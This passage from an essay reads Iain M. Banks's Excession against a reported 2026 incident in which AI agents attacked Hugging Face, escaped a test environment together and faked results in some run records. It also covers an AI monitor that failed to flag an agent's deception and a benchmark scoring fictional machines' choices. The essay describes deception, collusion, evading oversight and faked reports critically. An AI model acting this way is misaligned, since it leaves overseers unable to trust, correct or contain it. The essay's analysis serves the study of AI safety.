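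OpenAI could also end the agents' runs and read their reasoning afterwards. In the Culture, nobody has the authority to do either to a Mind, and the Killing Time got the Attitude Adjuster's thoughts only by force. This is probably the most important difference, though the agents' records weren't completely reliable. The agents had faked results in at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out having missed better fakes.

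The investigation resembles the novel more closely than the attack does. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them. That model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The Culture's citizens would have had the same difficulty with any account of the Interesting Times Gang's activities, since a Mind would have had to write it.

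The human part of the check was also limited. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A LessWrong commenter thought these terms were far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American plane crash investigators get.

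Later commentary has been mostly gloomy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape a test environment together, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent a repeat. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If more capable agents learn to organise without causing an outage, people may not get the same accidental help next time.

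### The case for alarm

*Excession* is alarming because none of its Minds is a villain. As far as the novel shows their motives, the conspirators were moved by the suffering of the Affront's victims. They still deceived their colleagues, armed a cruel regime and caused deaths, and the victims were no better off afterwards. If machines as intelligent as the Minds can go this wrong while trying to do good, good intentions aren't enough to make an AI safe.

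The humans were also powerless throughout. Abigail Nussbaum's *A Political History of the Future* (2018) points out that the Culture is radically free but governed by AIs whose decisions are too fast and complex for its citizens to match. It is peaceful by constitution, yet it builds warships. Nussbaum keeps returning to the "ever-baffling" question of whether readers are supposed to be on its side.

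Jacobs finds a similar unease in *Use of Weapons*. Diziet Sma, a Special Circumstances agent, admits to a recruit that her organisation can never be sure it is right, and says that ordinary rules of right and wrong break down in its work. He replies that some people might think this "just a good excuse for bad behavior". She agrees that perhaps it is, but says that at least Special Circumstances needs an excuse. The conspirators in *Excession* could have defended themselves in the same way. Once an organisation accepts that its rules don't apply in some cases, its members have to decide which cases those are, and each member will be tempted to include their own.

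Jacobs compares Special Circumstances to the locked closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a perfect city depends on the misery of one child. The comparison only partly fits *Excession*, because the people of Omelas know about the child and can leave, whereas the Culture's citizens didn't know about the conspiracy and so couldn't refuse to benefit from it.

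In the novel, the ship Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival compares the Minds to "barbarian kings" tempted by gold, though some online accounts attribute the comparison to Banks himself. It is therefore one side of an argument, made by a Mind that didn't know the whole story, rather than the author's verdict on the Minds. It also slightly helps the case for reassurance, because it shows a Mind objecting to what the others were doing.

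One good reply to the alarmed reader is that letting humans decide might not have gone better. If the Culture had voted on the Affront, a comfortable majority might well have chosen to leave the Affront's victims to suffer. So part of the disagreement is over whether people have a right to decide such things even when they would decide badly. An alarmed reader can say they do, but then shouldn't rest the argument only on how the war turned out.

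The other reply is that the conspirators' intentions weren't good enough. They cared about suffering but gave little weight to honesty or to other people's consent. A designer might therefore try to build an AI that cared about all three. I think this would help less than it seems to, because a Mind could value honesty in general and still lie when millions of lives appeared to depend on it. The designer would need the AI to stay honest even when it had the best arguments for lying.

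### The case that the novel proves nothing

A reader who judged the Minds by the novels alone would badly overestimate how often they conspire, because Banks needed conflict for his plots. Perfectly nice people who can have whatever they want don't make much of a story. Brown remarks that the possibilities for boredom in such a utopia are immense, and Jacobs says that Contact is central to all the Culture novels because that is where the conflict is.

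Other demands of storytelling make the Minds look safer than they might be. Banks later wrote five more Culture books, which would have been difficult if the conspirators had wrecked the Culture. A plot that nobody ever discovered would also have made a strange novel. And as Red Train Blog observes, the enemy, the Affront, are so violent towards every other creature that readers sympathise with the Culture. The same conspiracy would have looked much worse against a gentler enemy that less obviously needed correcting.

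Raven (2026), in *cultural critique commencing*, asks how both left-wing fans and free-market technology tycoons can hold up the Culture as a model. He suggests, following Jacobs, that the Culture is a liberal utopia and that both groups are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think. In November 2026 he began rereading all of Banks's science fiction to test this. He also says that readers have to ignore a lot in the books to see the Culture as something to aspire to.

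The sceptic's argument can be made precise with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change your mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The plot of *Excession* is not evidence for or against the claim that real superintelligences would be trustworthy without supervision. Banks had no superintelligence to observe when he published the novel in 1996, so he would have been just as likely to write this plot whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and a reader who gave the claim a 30 per cent chance before reading the book should still give it 30 per cent afterwards, however well Banks writes.

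This is correct up to a point, and it applies equally to hopeful and alarmed readers. It would not apply in the same way to a careful argument made by one of Banks's characters, because readers can check an argument without trusting whoever wrote it.

### Testing language models on fiction

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton turned science fiction into a set of benchmark questions, *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model list works in which a machine makes an important decision, and got 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books. The model then recalled the decisions, described each situation as a question, and added good and bad alternatives to the machine's choice. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

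People then judged 264 answers to 51 questions, about half of one per cent of all the answers. Where they agreed on whether a choice was acceptable, the researchers treated their verdict as correct. The machines in the stories had made acceptable choices only 21.2 per cent of the time. The language model agreed with people 79.4 per cent of the time without help, and 95.8 per cent when given a "constitution", a list of rules that the researchers generated from other stories in the collection. With prompts designed to make the model behave badly, its score fell to 23.3 per cent, but adding the constitution to those prompts raised it to 92.3 per cent.

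The last pair of figures is the most useful because it suggests that written rules can help a model resist bad instructions, at least in theory. The comparison with fictional machines is much less informative, since a low score for them mostly reflects the need for something to go wrong in a story.

The scoring also leaves out the hardest cases, because where people disagreed there was no correct answer for a model to match. A question like whether to start a war to free the Affront's victims would be left out.

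The researchers worked from the model's memory of the stories rather than the stories themselves, and they acknowledge that this caused errors. For example, their question about *The Terminator* has the military computer Skynet launch its missiles to protect life on the planet, when in the film it is protecting itself. They argue that a question doesn't have to match its source to be a good test of values, which is fair. But the entry for *Excession* may keep very little of the novel. In it, a ship flies into a bubble of strange physics, possibly a garbled memory of the zone around the sphere where engines fail. The entry has nothing to do with the conspiracy, so a model's answer to it is no guide to how that model would behave in one.

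Choosing the right answer is also much easier than acting on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew their actions were out of bounds, and might well have chosen that answer in a multiple-choice test. They were newer models than the one in the benchmark, so the incident doesn't show that the benchmark scores were wrong. But a test of whether an AI can identify acceptable actions can't detect an AI that identifies them and then does something else.

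### What a story can settle

A story can show that something is possible if the part that matters doesn't depend on invented science. *Excession* describes an AI that truly cares about victims and still deceives its colleagues, in enough detail for a reader to see that there is no contradiction. The conspirators needed private messages, colleagues who trusted them and a tempting bait, all of which human conspirators have used.

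The plot's discovery and defeat depended on one ship that could search other Minds in the middle of a battle and another that could build an enormous fleet unnoticed. The novel is therefore more convincing about how well-meaning machines could start such a plot than about how anyone would stop it. This somewhat supports the alarmed reader's view, but only about what could happen.

A story can also expose an assumption. Someone who has worried only about machines that hate people or are indifferent to them may never have considered one that cares about them and still lies. Economists call this unawareness. Reading the novel makes that person aware of the possibility but gives them no basis for estimating its probability.

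A single real incident can't supply that number either. In November 2026, a few months after the July attack on his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal estimate, and that measuring such failures can help people build protections but doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes. The same caution applies to an investigator's description of the attack as a warning shot.

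Researchers could run a narrower test by putting models from several companies on a shared message board, having one of them propose a plot for a good cause, and counting how often another model reports it to a human.
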